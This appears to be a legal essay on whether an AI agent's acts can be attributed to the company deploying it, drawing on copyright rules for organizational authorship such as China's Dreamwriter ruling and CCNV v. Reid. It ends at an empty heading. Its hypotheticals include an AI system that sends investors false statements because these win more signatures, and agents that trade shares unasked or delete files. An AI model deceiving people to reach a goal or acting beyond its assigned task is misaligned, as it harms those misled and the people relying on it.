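# Attributing AI agents' conduct to the organizations that deploy them: copyright's organizational-author rules as a template

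## What it means to attribute an AI agent's act to an organization

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and place orders. Sometimes an agent does something that nobody at the company ordered, and someone loses money or gets hurt. A court then has to decide whether the act counts as the company's own. Lawyers use the word "attribution" for treating an act as that of a particular person or organization. Copyright law in several countries has long done something similar by treating an organization as the author of works that other people made under its direction. The same approach could perhaps be applied to the acts of AI agents.

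The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a company that hands all its correspondence with investors to an AI system. The system adapts to its results, and it sends false statements about the company's products because these persuade more investors to sign. No employee checks the messages before they go out, so no employee knows about the false statements. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to draw someone into an agreement. The Law Commission thinks a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the company knew the statements were false, or that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If so, nobody is criminally liable. But this analysis assumes, in brackets, that the company "made" the statements.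 Attributing the AI system's act to the company would justify that assumption.

### Whose act, whether it was wrongful, and who pays

The investor messages raise three separate questions: whether they were the company's messages, whether sending them was wrongful, and who ends up paying the investors. These are easy to confuse because, in everyday speech, "the company is responsible" can be an answer to any of them.

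A state, like a company, can act only through others, so international lawyers carefully distinguish whether an act is the state's from whether it is legal. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, wrote in its commentary on state responsibility that attributing conduct to a state "says nothing, as such, about the legality" of that conduct. Under its rules, an official who disobeys instructions while acting in an official capacity still acts for the state, so an act can be the state's even if nobody ordered it. The commentary also explains that when private individuals seize an embassy, the seizure is not the host state's act, but the state is responsible for its own failure if it did not take the necessary steps to protect the building. Similarly, an AI agent's act might not be the act of the company that deployed it, but the decision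 to run the agent untested would certainly be the company's own.

An organization that is liable for a harm may not bear the whole cost. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how existing law applies to AI. It does not bind courts, but they will probably consult it. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from the developer.

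### The ordinary routes to an organization

The most straightforward route is direct liability, which is liability for one's own wrong. A delivery firm that sends out a driver without checking for a licence has been careless itself, whatever one thinks of the driver. Direct liability needs no attribution of anybody else's act, but it does usually need fault, and fault can be missing. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant after its makers have tested it rigorously and followed every standard. Some injury of this sort was foreseeable, even if very unlikely. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, though, they breached no duty and the family's negligence claim fails. (The trust in the diagnostic example has no such way out, because hospitals owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, one that stays with the hospital whoever does the work.)

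Vicarious liability is liability without fault for another person's wrong, based on one's relationship to that person. The standard case is employment. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a store clerk, whose hours and methods the owner sets, with an electrician who fixes the lights using his own tools and judgment. The clerk is typically an employee, and the owner is liable for the clerk's wrongs, while the electrician is typically an independent contractor.

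Even the clerk's acts are attributed to the employer only if they fall within the scope of employment. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law on acting through others, treats employees as within that scope when they do assigned work or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. They leave it when they take up an "independent course of conduct" not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who hits a cyclist while making deliveries is within the scope, but one who borrows the van for a weekend at the beach has probably left it. Lawyers traditionally call such a departure a frolic. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), the Arizona Supreme Court applied much the same rule to an employee's careless driving on an out-of-town work trip.

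Whether a contract made by an agent binds an organization depends mostly on the agent's authority. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. They have apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes they have authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which a record company sent an agent to hire singers for promotional recitals. The company had privately told him to promise pay only out of each recital's revenues. He promised unconditional pay, as was normal in the trade, and the company was liable because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction.

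Product liability falls on whoever made or supplied a defective product. The Law Commission cites *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the producer rather than the retailer was liable in negligence. From the 1980s, European countries added a dedicated product liability regime, under which an injured person can sometimes sue the importer or supplier instead. For AI agents, product liability would tend to fall on the developer, which builds the model or the agent software, and less obviously on the deployer, which puts the agent to work for its own purposes.

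### Why vicarious liability stops at software

If a salesman had sent the messages in the investor case in the course of his job, the investors could very likely have sued his employer without proving that anyone in management had been careless. They would have relied on vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for a wrong its employee commits. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty or commit a legal wrong, and the organization that deploys it has no wrong to answer for vicariously.

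According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also concluded that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, but not for the tool itself.

US law reaches the same conclusion through its definition of agency. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" agrees to act on behalf of another "person" and subject to that person's control. This definition counts corporations as persons, but not computer programs. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, therefore calls the statutory phrase "electronic agent" oxymoronic. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, similarly concludes that with today's systems, if there is a legal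 agent at all, it is the party that deploys the AI.

DeMott treats the program not as an agent but as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can argue that an employee was on a frolic, acting for personal reasons outside the job, but a company can't make that argument about an instrument. DeMott is explicit that a malfunction leaves the user in the same position, even when neither user nor designer anticipated it. On this view, attribution is close to automatic, and the company can hardly argue that the AI acted by itself.

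The instrument view doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, a typewriter has one typist, but *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the firm that trains a model, the firm that hosts it, the firm that builds a product around it and the user who types the request all steer what it does. "The person who uses it" could describe more than one of them. Second, an instrument has no state of mind. When a salesman lies to investors, a court can sometimes attribute his knowledge of the lie to his employer along with his act, but a fax machine has no knowledge to attribute. Treating the AI system as an instrument would therefore establish the Law Commission's bracketed point, that the company "made" the statements, but would not resolve its harder problem about knowledge and recklessness.

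An AI agent also cannot share the liability. As the law firm Venable observes in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, a human agent who exceeds his authority can be personally liable, but an AI agent cannot. Venable adds that US courts have yet to rule definitively on whether a company is liable for what its AI agent does outside the limits the company set. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts that an "electronic agent" forms, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The Act assumes attribution, much as the bracket does, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

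Desai and Riedl (2026) argue more generally, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, that because AI agents are fundamentally software, agency law should serve as a list of harms for engineers to design against, for example through the interfaces that govern what one program may request from another. That seems right as a way to prevent harm, but it is less help to an investor who has already lost money. A court still needs some rule for deciding that investor's claim. The definition of "person" prevents a court from simply applying agency law to the program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from borrowing the considerations that courts use when they attribute human acts to organizations.

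### Sponsorship, control and benefit

Three such considerations come up again and again, and each can serve as a test.

An organization meets the **sponsorship test** if it initiated the activity and let it proceed under its name or auspices. Lending a name is not enough. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott discusses, Albert Arillotta bought old railcars with a check that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express because it had given Arillotta an e-mail address at its domain. The court held that the address did not give him authority to buy railcars, since by that reasoning a night watchman with a company address could sign the president's contracts. The case concerned apparent authority, but it illustrates the point because Recovery Express had lent its name without initiating the purchase. A company that launches a customer-service chatbot on its own website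 both initiates the activity and lends its name to it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that under the Taskforce's analysis a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf.

The **control test** is whether the organization had the right or the practical power to direct, limit and stop the activity, whether or not it used that power. The American Law Institute's definition of an employee covers anyone whose principal "controls or has the right to control" how the work gets done, so a store owner who goes home at noon still controls the clerk. The International Law Commission has a stricter rule for people who are not state officials. Their conduct is attributed to a state if they were "in fact acting" on its instructions or under its direction or control.

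If attribution depended on the control actually exercised, it would perversely favor a company that never checked what its AI agent was doing over one that supervised its agent closely. Basing attribution on the right to control avoids this problem, but several organizations can each hold part of that right. The Law Commission notes that a healthcare provider could stop using a diagnostic system at once yet have had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data may have influenced the system significantly from a distance.

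Under the **benefit test**, attribution depends on whether the activity served the organization's purposes or profit. This test also has two versions, one based on intended benefit and the other on benefit received. The US Department of Justice (2008) tells prosecutors that a corporation is criminally liable for an agent's acts only if the agent acted within the scope of his duties and intended, "at least in part, to benefit the corporation." Under this version, the scheme need not have paid off. Benefit received matters in ratification. As Venable explains, a principal who knows the material facts and accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act makes it count as authorized from the start. An AI agent that pays a supplier's invoice twice is doing the company's business but brings it only a loss. If the company in the investor case discovers how its system won those signatures and keeps the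 money anyway, the benefit is both intended and received.

In the employment cases, courts ask whether the employee intended to benefit the employer. This test is hard to apply to software because courts have no settled way of finding an intention in a program. The closest substitute is probably the organization's purpose in deploying it.

The tests can lead to different results on the same facts. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), another of DeMott's cases, a woman sued after a website's operator posted an e-mail alleging that she owned paintings looted in the Second World War. One defendant was a commercial sponsor that had given the operator $8,000. The sponsor may well have expected to benefit, but its contract gave it no right to control what the operator published, and all the judges agreed that it was not vicariously liable. DeMott reasons that hardly anyone signs a contract without expecting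 some benefit, so a test based on expected benefit alone would attribute far too much. This commercial sponsor would probably fail the sponsorship test too, because the operator ran the site and chose what to post.

Attribution also depends heavily on how one describes the "activity". If the AI system's activity was writing to investors, the company started it, could have stopped it and wanted the proceeds. If it was lying to investors, the company did not start it, and perhaps nobody there wanted it. The employment cases support the broader description, because an employee who does assigned work badly is still doing assigned work. But a broad enough description would cover anything an agent does while it is switched on, including acts as remote from its task as the weekend at the beach.

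### Why look to copyright

Copyright is a natural place to look for a template because it can make an organization the author of something it did not itself make, a result that vicarious liability cannot produce. In the United States, the author of a "work made for hire" is the employer or, in certain listed cases, the party that commissioned the work. Chinese law similarly treats an organization as the author of "legal-entity works", which are made under its auspices and express its will, and for which it bears responsibility. Neither rule depends on finding that the person who made the work did anything wrong. The organization is the author from the outset, whereas a vicariously liable employer answers for somebody else's act. The Chinese criteria also resemble the tests above, with auspices similar to sponsorship and will similar to control. However, organizations usually want to claim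 authorship, whereas they would rather disown responsibility for a rogue agent. Both copyright rules also developed around human writers, so it is not obvious that they can apply without one.

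## Tencent's Dreamwriter article and China's rule on works of organizations

In late 2019 a district court in Shenzhen applied China's rule on works of organizations to an article that software had written in two minutes. The technology company Tencent used the software, called Dreamwriter, to produce financial news, and another company had copied one of its stock-market reports. The court held that copyright protected the report and that Tencent was its author. Attributing the report to Tencent still depended on the people who had set up the software, so how far the ruling helps with AI agents depends on what the rule requires of those people.

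### The three elements of Article 11

Under Article 11 of the National People's Congress' *Copyright Law of China (2020)*, the author of a work is normally the natural person who creates it. An organization is instead "deemed the author" if people created the work under its auspices, the work represents its will, and the organization bears responsibility for the work. Although this is called the rule on legal-entity works, it also covers organizations without legal personality.

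"Auspices" translates *zhuchi*, which means presiding over something or taking charge of it. Paying for a work is not enough, although an English version of the original 1990 statute, *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China* (1990), might suggest otherwise because it uses "sponsorship" instead. Under the law's implementing regulations, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, hosts in English, organizing another person's creation, advising on it or supplying materials for it does not count as creating. A foundation that pays a novelist's rent is not her co-author. By the same reasoning, a firm that only rents out the computers on which an AI agent runs would have a weak claim to be the author of what the agent writes. This regulation is a little hard to reconcile with Article 11, since presiding over a work is itself a kind of organizing. Presumably the organization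 has to contribute the will as well.

The lawyer Rui Wang says the organization's will is the hardest element to apply. China's copyright administration sent a court in Liaoning province a circular on legal-entity works, but it only listed the three conditions, and it does not bind judges. Wang reports that in practice people look for the organization's will in the name on the work, in its content, and in its purpose. For content, they consider whether the work reads as the organization's position or as one employee's self-expression. For purpose, they consider especially whose name the work was meant to carry from the start. A government press office's report on the state of intellectual property protection easily qualifies, and a book that a group of employees write for their company's anniversary probably does too.

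The name on a work is evidence of will, and under Article 12 it also creates a presumption that whoever is named is the author, unless someone proves otherwise. The copyright administration published a draft revision of the regulations in July 2026. According to China IP Law Update's *China's National Copyright Administration Releases Draft Amendments to Copyright Law Implementing Regulations* (2026), the draft would add a presumption that whoever is named on a work also owns the copyright. The draft contains nothing about AI, an omission that Xu (2026), in *Putting the 2020 Copyright Law into Practice*, takes to be deliberate while the courts are still working out the law.

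An organization needs little evidence to prove a legal-entity work when nobody else claims it. *Beijing Film Law Firm v. Baidu*, a 2018 case before the Beijing Internet Court, concerned a law firm's article analyzing 2,589 court cases from the film industry. Baidu, which ran the platform where a copy had appeared, objected that the firm had not shown that it had organized anyone to write the article, or that the article's conception and tone reflected the firm's will. The court found for the firm on this point. The article had first appeared on the firm's own WeChat account under the firm's name alone, it opened a series the firm had planned, and it analyzed the cases from the firm's perspective. The firm also produced outlines and drafts, although it had saved some of them only after publication. The judges recited all three conditions for a legal-entity work but made no separate finding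 on the responsibility condition.

### Works that employees make in their jobs

Under Article 18 of the copyright law, most of what employees write at work is what Wang calls "occupational work", not a legal-entity work. The official-looking English term, "work for hire", is misleading because the American phrase means nearly the opposite. A composer employed by a company who writes a piece of music as part of her duties, but not for a specific company purpose, is its author and normally keeps the copyright. Her employer gets priority in using the music within its own business, and for two years she needs the employer's consent to let a third party use it in the same way.

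If employees write software or draw up engineering plans mainly with their employer's resources and under its responsibility, the employer gets every right except the right to be named as author. The same rule applies to anything the staff of newspapers and broadcasters produce. The employee is still the author in these cases. If an organization commissions a work, the copyright belongs to whoever did the work unless a contract provides otherwise.

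So employment is not sufficient to make the organization the author, and it seems not to be necessary either. Jiang's *More is Less* argues that China confused its courts by combining continental European rules with Anglo-American ones. One of Jiang's remedies is to make employment a precondition of legal-entity works, which would be pointless if it were one already. The lack of an employment requirement is the main attraction of the Chinese rule as a template, because an organization cannot employ software but can preside over what it does.

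### How the Dreamwriter article came about

A Tencent affiliate in Beijing built Dreamwriter in 2015. The plaintiff, Tencent's Shenzhen arm, ran it under an exclusive license. According to a WIPO case summary, the license also made the Shenzhen company the owner of whatever Dreamwriter wrote. The two affiliates signed the license on May 13, 2019, eleven days before the Shenzhen company sued, and made it retroactive to August 2015.

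The article dates from August 20, 2018, when the Shanghai index had risen by 0.11%. Dreamwriter collected and analyzed market data, wrote the article once certain trigger conditions were met, proofread it, and sent it to Tencent's platforms. It was online within two minutes of the end of trading, with a closing line stating that Tencent's robot Dreamwriter had written it automatically. Later that day, a Shanghai company, Yingxun, put the same text on its own website. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020) notes that Yingxun copied the closing line too.

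Before the software wrote the article, Tencent's team had chosen which data to feed in and in what format, set the trigger conditions, picked the article templates and the body of text that supplied the phrasing, and trained the proofreading algorithm. The deciding question was whether any of this was "creation", which the regulations define as intellectual activity that directly produces a work. The court conceded that no person had taken part if creation meant only the two minutes of writing, but it thought this view was too narrow. It reasoned that the software did not run on its own and that the way it ran reflected the team's choices, so the preparation was part of the creation. An ordinary journalist chooses material and style while writing, whereas Tencent's team chose them beforehand. The court regarded this gap as a normal feature of writing by software that did not make the article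 any less original.

After finding that the article was a work, the court had to decide whose work it was. Rouse's *腾讯机器人Dreamwriter撰写文章获著作权保护*, a bilingual note from an intellectual property firm, gives the reasoning most fully in its Chinese text. Several teams with separate tasks had made the article under Tencent's direction, and as a whole it reflected Tencent's need and intention to publish stock-market summaries. The court therefore held that it was a legal-entity work. Yingxun had already taken down its copy, and the court ordered it to pay 1,500 yuan (about $216) for Tencent's losses and reasonable costs combined.

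Tencent would pass all three tests for attribution. It launched the service and published the article on its own site under its own name (sponsorship), it decided how the software ran and could have switched it off (control), and it wanted the articles for its financial news business (benefit). The case is therefore a poor guide to what should happen when the tests give different results. The court also did not have to choose between organizations, because the company that built the software and the one that ran it belonged to the same group and had settled the ownership between themselves. A developer and a deployer that are each trying to avoid paying for an accident will not agree so readily on who is responsible.

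The court's description of Tencent's will is the more useful part of the ruling. The court found it enough that Tencent wanted summaries of the stock market, and did not look for anyone at the company who had wanted this particular article, with its sentences about oil and telecommunications shares. If a court described an AI agent's activity in equally general terms, the company in the investor case would find it hard to deny that the false letters expressed its will.

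Still, Dreamwriter filled in templates, so the team that chose the template, vocabulary and trigger had settled most of what the article would look like. A reader could probably have guessed the next day's report from the last one. A company that deploys a modern AI agent typically gives it a goal and some tools and lets it choose the steps. This weakens the argument that the result reflects the company's earlier choices, to an extent that later Chinese rulings show.

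### When a user writes the prompts

The Beijing Internet Court had already considered purely automatic output in the law firm's case. Baidu argued that a legal database had generated the firm's article at the press of a button, so the court had the database produce reports for comparison. The firm's text was different. The judges also decided that an automatic report would have no author, because the developer had not entered the search terms and the user had done nothing except enter them. The court remarked that the database had, in a sense, "created" the report, but a work needs a human creator, so the report was not a work.

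However, the court gave the rights in the report to the user rather than leaving it free for anyone to take. The user had paid for the software and had a reason to circulate the result, while the developer had already earned its fee. This reasoning about incentives resembles the benefit test more than anything in Article 11. The ruling also shows that a court can assign a machine's output to someone without calling that person its author.

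Users of image generators can do much more than enter a search term. In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li sued Liu for using a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, an AI model that turns written descriptions into images. The court held that Li was the author. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024), Li had selected more than 150 prompts, arranged their order, set the model's parameters and kept adjusting both until the picture matched what he had in mind. No organization claimed the picture, so Article 11's rule for organizations was not at issue. But the decision favored the person who gave the instructions over whoever had built the model.

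Courts became stricter in 2025. In March, a court in Zhangjiagang dismissed a claim over AI-generated images because they lacked "author-driven expressions", as *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) reports. The court reasoned that the user has no copyright where the AI determines most of the output. The lawyers Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two further refusals in *Intellectual Property 2026*. In September, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claimant who could not produce complete records of how the content was made, and in November a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district held that prompts written as an unstructured list were mere ideas. China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes in September 2026 but left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright at all, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines,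 leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

If these rulings were applied to responsibility, they would favor companies that exercise little control over their agents, just as a test of control actually exercised would. They would even favor a company that kept no records over one that kept good records.

I think someone who borrows the rule carefully could avoid this strictness, because it comes from a different part of the analysis. The Shenzhen court first decided whether there was a work, which required human choices that shaped the text, and then whose work it was, which required Tencent's direction and general purpose. The refusals of 2025 concern the first question. That question matters in copyright because copyright grants a monopoly, and there is little reason to grant one over something no person created. A false letter to an investor does damage whether or not a human shaped its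 sentences, so only the second question, whose letter it was, needs an answer.

### The Japanese and French versions

Two other countries have similar rules. Under Article 15 of Japan's Copyright Act, an employer is the author of a work that an employee makes on the employer's initiative and in the course of the employee's duties, if the employer publishes it under its own name and no contract or work rule provides otherwise. Computer programs don't have to be published under the employer's name, presumably because so much software is never released to the public.

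France's Intellectual Property Code recognizes the "collective work". The usual example is a dictionary. A person or company initiates the work, then edits and publishes it under its own direction and name. Many people's contributions merge so thoroughly that it is impossible to give each contributor a separate right in the whole. The rights belong to whoever's name the work is published under, unless someone proves otherwise.

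The Japanese rule is harder to extend to AI agents than the Chinese one because it requires an employee. The French rule doesn't, and its idea of merged contributions suits a system in which nobody can separate what the developer, deployer and user each added. But it still assumes human contributors. Both rules also rely heavily on publication under a name. This works for a chatbot on a company's website, but an agent that deletes a customer's files publishes nothing, and the deletion may not carry a name.

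Neither country makes the organization's responsibility a condition of its authorship. That turns out to be an advantage.

### Whether "bears responsibility" is circular

Suppose an investor argues that a company must answer for its AI system's letters because, by analogy with Article 11, the company is their author. The company can reply that it is the author only if it bears responsibility for the letters, which is the point in dispute. This problem rarely arises in copyright disputes. Tencent, for example, willingly accepted responsibility for its stock report because doing so helped it win.

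The argument is circular only if responsibility has to come from authorship, and China's copyright law suggests that it does not. Under Article 18, employees can write software under their employer's responsibility and still be the software's authors. This would be impossible if responsibility came only from authorship. An organization must therefore be able to bear responsibility for a work on some other basis, though the statute does not define one.

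Liability under some other law would be one such basis. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the Guangzhou Internet Court held in February 2024 that an AI platform had infringed copyright because users who typed "Ultraman" could get pictures of the Japanese superhero. The platform was liable whether or not anyone was the author of the new pictures. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidance, which leaves the copyright question open, also deals with liability directly. CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* lists deepfakes and cloned voices among the material that can lead to civil liability. Responsibility established this way does not depend on authorship, but it makes the template redundant, because calling the platform the author adds nothing once it is liable under ordinary law.

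A more promising basis is that the organization took responsibility before anything went wrong. It may have put its name on the output, approved it, or promised customers that it would stand behind it. A court can find these facts without first deciding who the author is. Tencent published Dreamwriter's report on its own site with its own name in the closing line, which is about as clear as such evidence gets. But the same facts also prove the organization's will, so responsibility would hardly be a separate condition. The law firm's case suggests that the two conditions are sometimes not separate in practice.

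A company could also decline responsibility by attaching a notice to every message stating that the AI wrote it and that the company does not vouch for the contents. If such notices worked, the organizations with the most dangerous agents would have the strongest reason to use them. Copyright cases are unlikely to test these notices, but the Dreamwriter case offers a hint. The article's closing line attributed the writing to a robot, and the court still treated the article as Tencent's. However, the line also identified the robot as Tencent's, and Tencent wanted the credit. A real disclaimer would be a harder case, closer to the one a Hangzhou court faced over a chatbot's promise.

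It is probably better to leave out the responsibility condition, as Japan and France do, and treat responsibility as the conclusion. A court would ask whether the organization presided over the activity and whether the activity expressed its will in the general sense that satisfied the Shenzhen court. Both questions are about what happened, so the test is no longer circular. The result then depends on the second question. The false letters to investors would be the company's, because it had given the system the job of writing to investors. If the same system began trading shares without being asked, the company would still have launched it and could still have stopped it, but it would be much harder to find the company's will in the trades.

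## US work made for hire: CCNV v. Reid and Thaler v. Perlmutter

American copyright law also treats organizations as authors of other people's work, but it relies mainly on employment, which China's rule on legal-entity works does not require. A newspaper, for example, is the author of an article written by its staff reporter. The American test of employment is worth examining because it came from outside copyright, even though the rule looks like a poor template for AI agents, which nobody can employ. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court took this control test from the common law of agency, where courts used it to decide which workers' accidents an employer had to pay for. Applying the test to accidents caused by AI agents would therefore return it to its original field.

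### The two branches of the definition

Under the Copyright Act of 1976, a work is made for hire if an employee prepares it within the scope of employment, a phrase that also limits an employer's vicarious liability. The employer and employee don't need to sign anything about copyright.

Commissioned works by outsiders can also qualify, but only if they belong to one of nine categories and both sides sign a document calling them works made for hire. The categories are contributions to collective works, parts of films and other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases. A novel fits none of these categories, so a company that commissions one can buy the copyright from the novelist but can't become the novel's author. This matters because authors or their heirs can cancel many sales of copyright decades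 later, while nobody can cancel an employer's ownership of a work made for hire.

The list is odd because it resulted from a bargain. The Copyright Office's 1963 draft covered only employees, and book publishers objected that they would have to employ people who preferred to freelance. The next draft let any commissioned work qualify if the parties agreed in writing. Authors' representatives then objected that publishers would make everyone sign. In 1965 the two sides settled on four categories of works that writers usually produced "at the instance, direction, and risk of a publisher or producer," and Congress later added the rest.

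### Who prompted the work, who could direct it and who paid

The word "instance" in that phrase also appears in an older test. The Copyright Act of 1909 provided that "author" included an employer in the case of works made for hire, but it defined neither "employer" nor "works made for hire." Courts at first applied this rule only to ordinary employees. For freelancers, they made the weaker presumption that the artist had silently agreed to hand over the copyright.

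In *Marvel v. Kirby* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, recounts how it merged the two lines of cases from 1966 onward. The merged rule made the hiring party the author if the work was done at its "instance and expense," whether or not the creator was an employee. The judges in 1966 credited the phrase to a well-known treatise, but later judges on the court apparently could not find it there.

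"Instance" covers who prompted the work, who took part in it and who had the power to supervise it. That power can be enough even if unused, for example when the parties have worked together so long that close supervision is unnecessary. "Expense" covers who provided the resources and, roughly, who stood to lose money if the work failed. Payment of a flat fee counts toward treating the hiring party as the author, while royalties count against it because the creator shares the risk.

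Jack Kirby's case shows how far the test reaches. Kirby drew comics for Marvel as a freelancer between 1958 and 1963, without an office or supplies from the company. Marvel paid him a flat rate for each page it accepted and nothing for pages it rejected. After his death, his children tried to cancel Marvel's rights, which they could do only if the drawings were not made for hire. The court found that they were. Kirby drew on assignment for Marvel's existing titles, and Marvel could reject or change his pages. His children argued that a "right to supervise" had to be a legal right, presumably a contractual one, but the court found no such requirement in its earlier cases. The court had more trouble with expense, because Kirby bore the risk that a page would be rejected. It ultimately thought this requirement was met, because Kirby could expect to be paid under the standing arrangement, while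 Marvel bore the risk that a comic would not sell.

Kirby's children also pointed to disputes over who had invented the characters. The Second Circuit considered this mostly irrelevant, since Marvel had hired Kirby for his ingenuity. Companies likewise choose AI agents partly because the agents find methods nobody at the company would have thought of. If a company tells an agent to collect its unpaid invoices, can stop it at any time and pays for the computing, the agent's activity is at the company's instance and expense, however inventive its methods are.

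The same court had set a limit in a 1974 case about Superman. The character's creators had revised and expanded their material at a publisher's request, but this did not make the publisher the author, because they had created Superman four years before they began working with that publisher. A company that deploys an AI agent could argue similarly when the harm comes from a flaw that was in the model before the company used it. The analogy is imperfect, since the flaw may be old while the harmful act is new, but the argument would at least direct attention to the developer.

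The instance requirement combines much of the sponsorship and control tests. The expense requirement differs more from the benefit test than it may seem, because it depends on who bore the cost and the risk rather than on who hoped to gain. A sponsor that pays a fixed sum and has no say in the work would satisfy at most the expense requirement.

The test still applies to works made before 1978. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Boston applied it to The Game of Life, a 1960 board game. According to Justia's *Markham Concepts, Inc. v. Hasbro, Inc* (2021), a toy developer had the initial concept and recruited a designer, Bill Markham, to build the prototype. Markham's successors lost because the game was a work for hire. IPWatchdog's *First Circuit Rules Markham’s Development of ‘The Game of Life’ Was Work* (2021) reports that the judges doubted the Supreme Court had "casually and implicitly"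 abolished the test when it interpreted the 1976 Act in *Reid*.

### The sculpture in *Reid*

The Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV) was a Washington organization that campaigned against homelessness. In 1985 one of its trustees, Mitch Snyder, and other members planned a Nativity scene for a Christmas pageant, with a homeless Black family huddled on a steam grate in place of the Holy Family. They chose the title, "Third World America," and the inscription. They then found a Baltimore sculptor, James Earl Reid, who agreed to make the three figures for no more than $15,000 in costs and to donate his labor. The parties did not sign a contract or discuss copyright.

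CCNV had firm ideas about how the statue should look. Reid's early sketch had the mother seated and the father standing, but after Snyder took him to see people sleeping on grates, he drew only reclining figures. Reid wanted suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, but CCNV insisted on a shopping cart. Reid delivered the statue on Christmas Eve, twelve days late. The dispute began when Snyder planned a fundraising tour and Reid objected that the material was too weak to travel, and each side registered the copyright for itself.

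The trial judge found for CCNV because it had been the motivating force behind the statue and had directed Reid until he produced what its members wanted. The appeals court reversed. Sculpture was not among the nine categories and there was no signed agreement, so everything depended on whether Reid was an "employee," a word the Act does not define. Lower courts and the parties had offered four readings:

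- The creator is an employee whenever the hiring party has the right to control the product.
- The creator is an employee when the hiring party actually controlled the making of that particular work.
- "Employee" has its ordinary meaning in the common law of agency.
- Only formal, salaried staff are employees.

The Supreme Court chose the agency reading because "scope of employment" is a term from agency law, and when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts presume it intends that meaning. The Court rejected the salaried-staff reading because the Act does not contain the words "formal" or "salaried," and supporters of that reading could not agree on what it meant.

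In CCNV v. Reid, the Supreme Court rejected tests based on the hiring party's control of the product. Anyone who orders a work can specify what it should be like, so a test based on the right to control the product would treat nearly every commissioned work as the work of an employee. The statute's nine categories of commissioned works and its requirement of a signed agreement would then rarely matter. A test based on actual control would also leave both sides unsure who the author would be until the work was nearly finished, because the answer would depend on how closely the client had supervised it. A client who had failed to buy the copyright could even claim it years later by proving that supervision.

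This second objection carries over to AI agents. A company that buys insurance or negotiates a contract with a developer needs to know beforehand to whom the agent's acts will be attributed. If that depended on how closely somebody was watching the agent at the time of an accident, the parties could not price the risk. An actual-control test also rewards companies that don't watch their agents at all, which is a separate problem.

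The Court applied agency law, under which no single factor is decisive. It considered the hiring party's right to control "the manner and means" of production, along with twelve other factors. Five concern the job: the skill it requires, who supplies the tools, where the work takes place, how long the relationship lasts, and whether the hiring party can assign more projects. Another five concern the worker: how free they are to choose their hours, their role in hiring and paying assistants, how they are paid, whether they receive employee benefits, and how they are treated for tax purposes. The last two are whether the work is part of the hiring party's regular business and whether the hiring party is in business at all.

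Almost all of the factors indicated that Reid was an independent contractor. He had a skilled occupation and his own tools. His studio was in another city, which made daily supervision from Washington practically impossible. CCNV hired him for less than two months, could not assign him another project, and let him decide his hours and choose his assistants. It paid him for completing one job, gave him no benefits, and paid no payroll taxes. It was not a business and did not regularly make sculptures. CCNV's close direction of the statue's appearance could not outweigh these factors because it concerned the product, and customers often give independent contractors such directions, as when they tell a builder exactly where to put the windows.

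CCNV would probably have won under the instance and expense test. It had the idea, it could and did reject Reid's proposals, and it covered the costs while he gave his time. CCNV argued that Congress had meant to keep the older cases on control. The Court replied that the compromise dated from 1965, a year before any federal court applied the doctrine to a commissioned work, so Congress had no such cases to keep. The Court left open whether CCNV and Reid might be joint authors, if they had intended to merge their contributions into a single whole.

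CCNV would also pass the sponsorship test for attribution, because it initiated the display and exhibited it as its own, and the benefit test, because it planned to use the statue to raise money. Whether it would pass the control test depends on what one thinks it had to control.

### Where the control test came from

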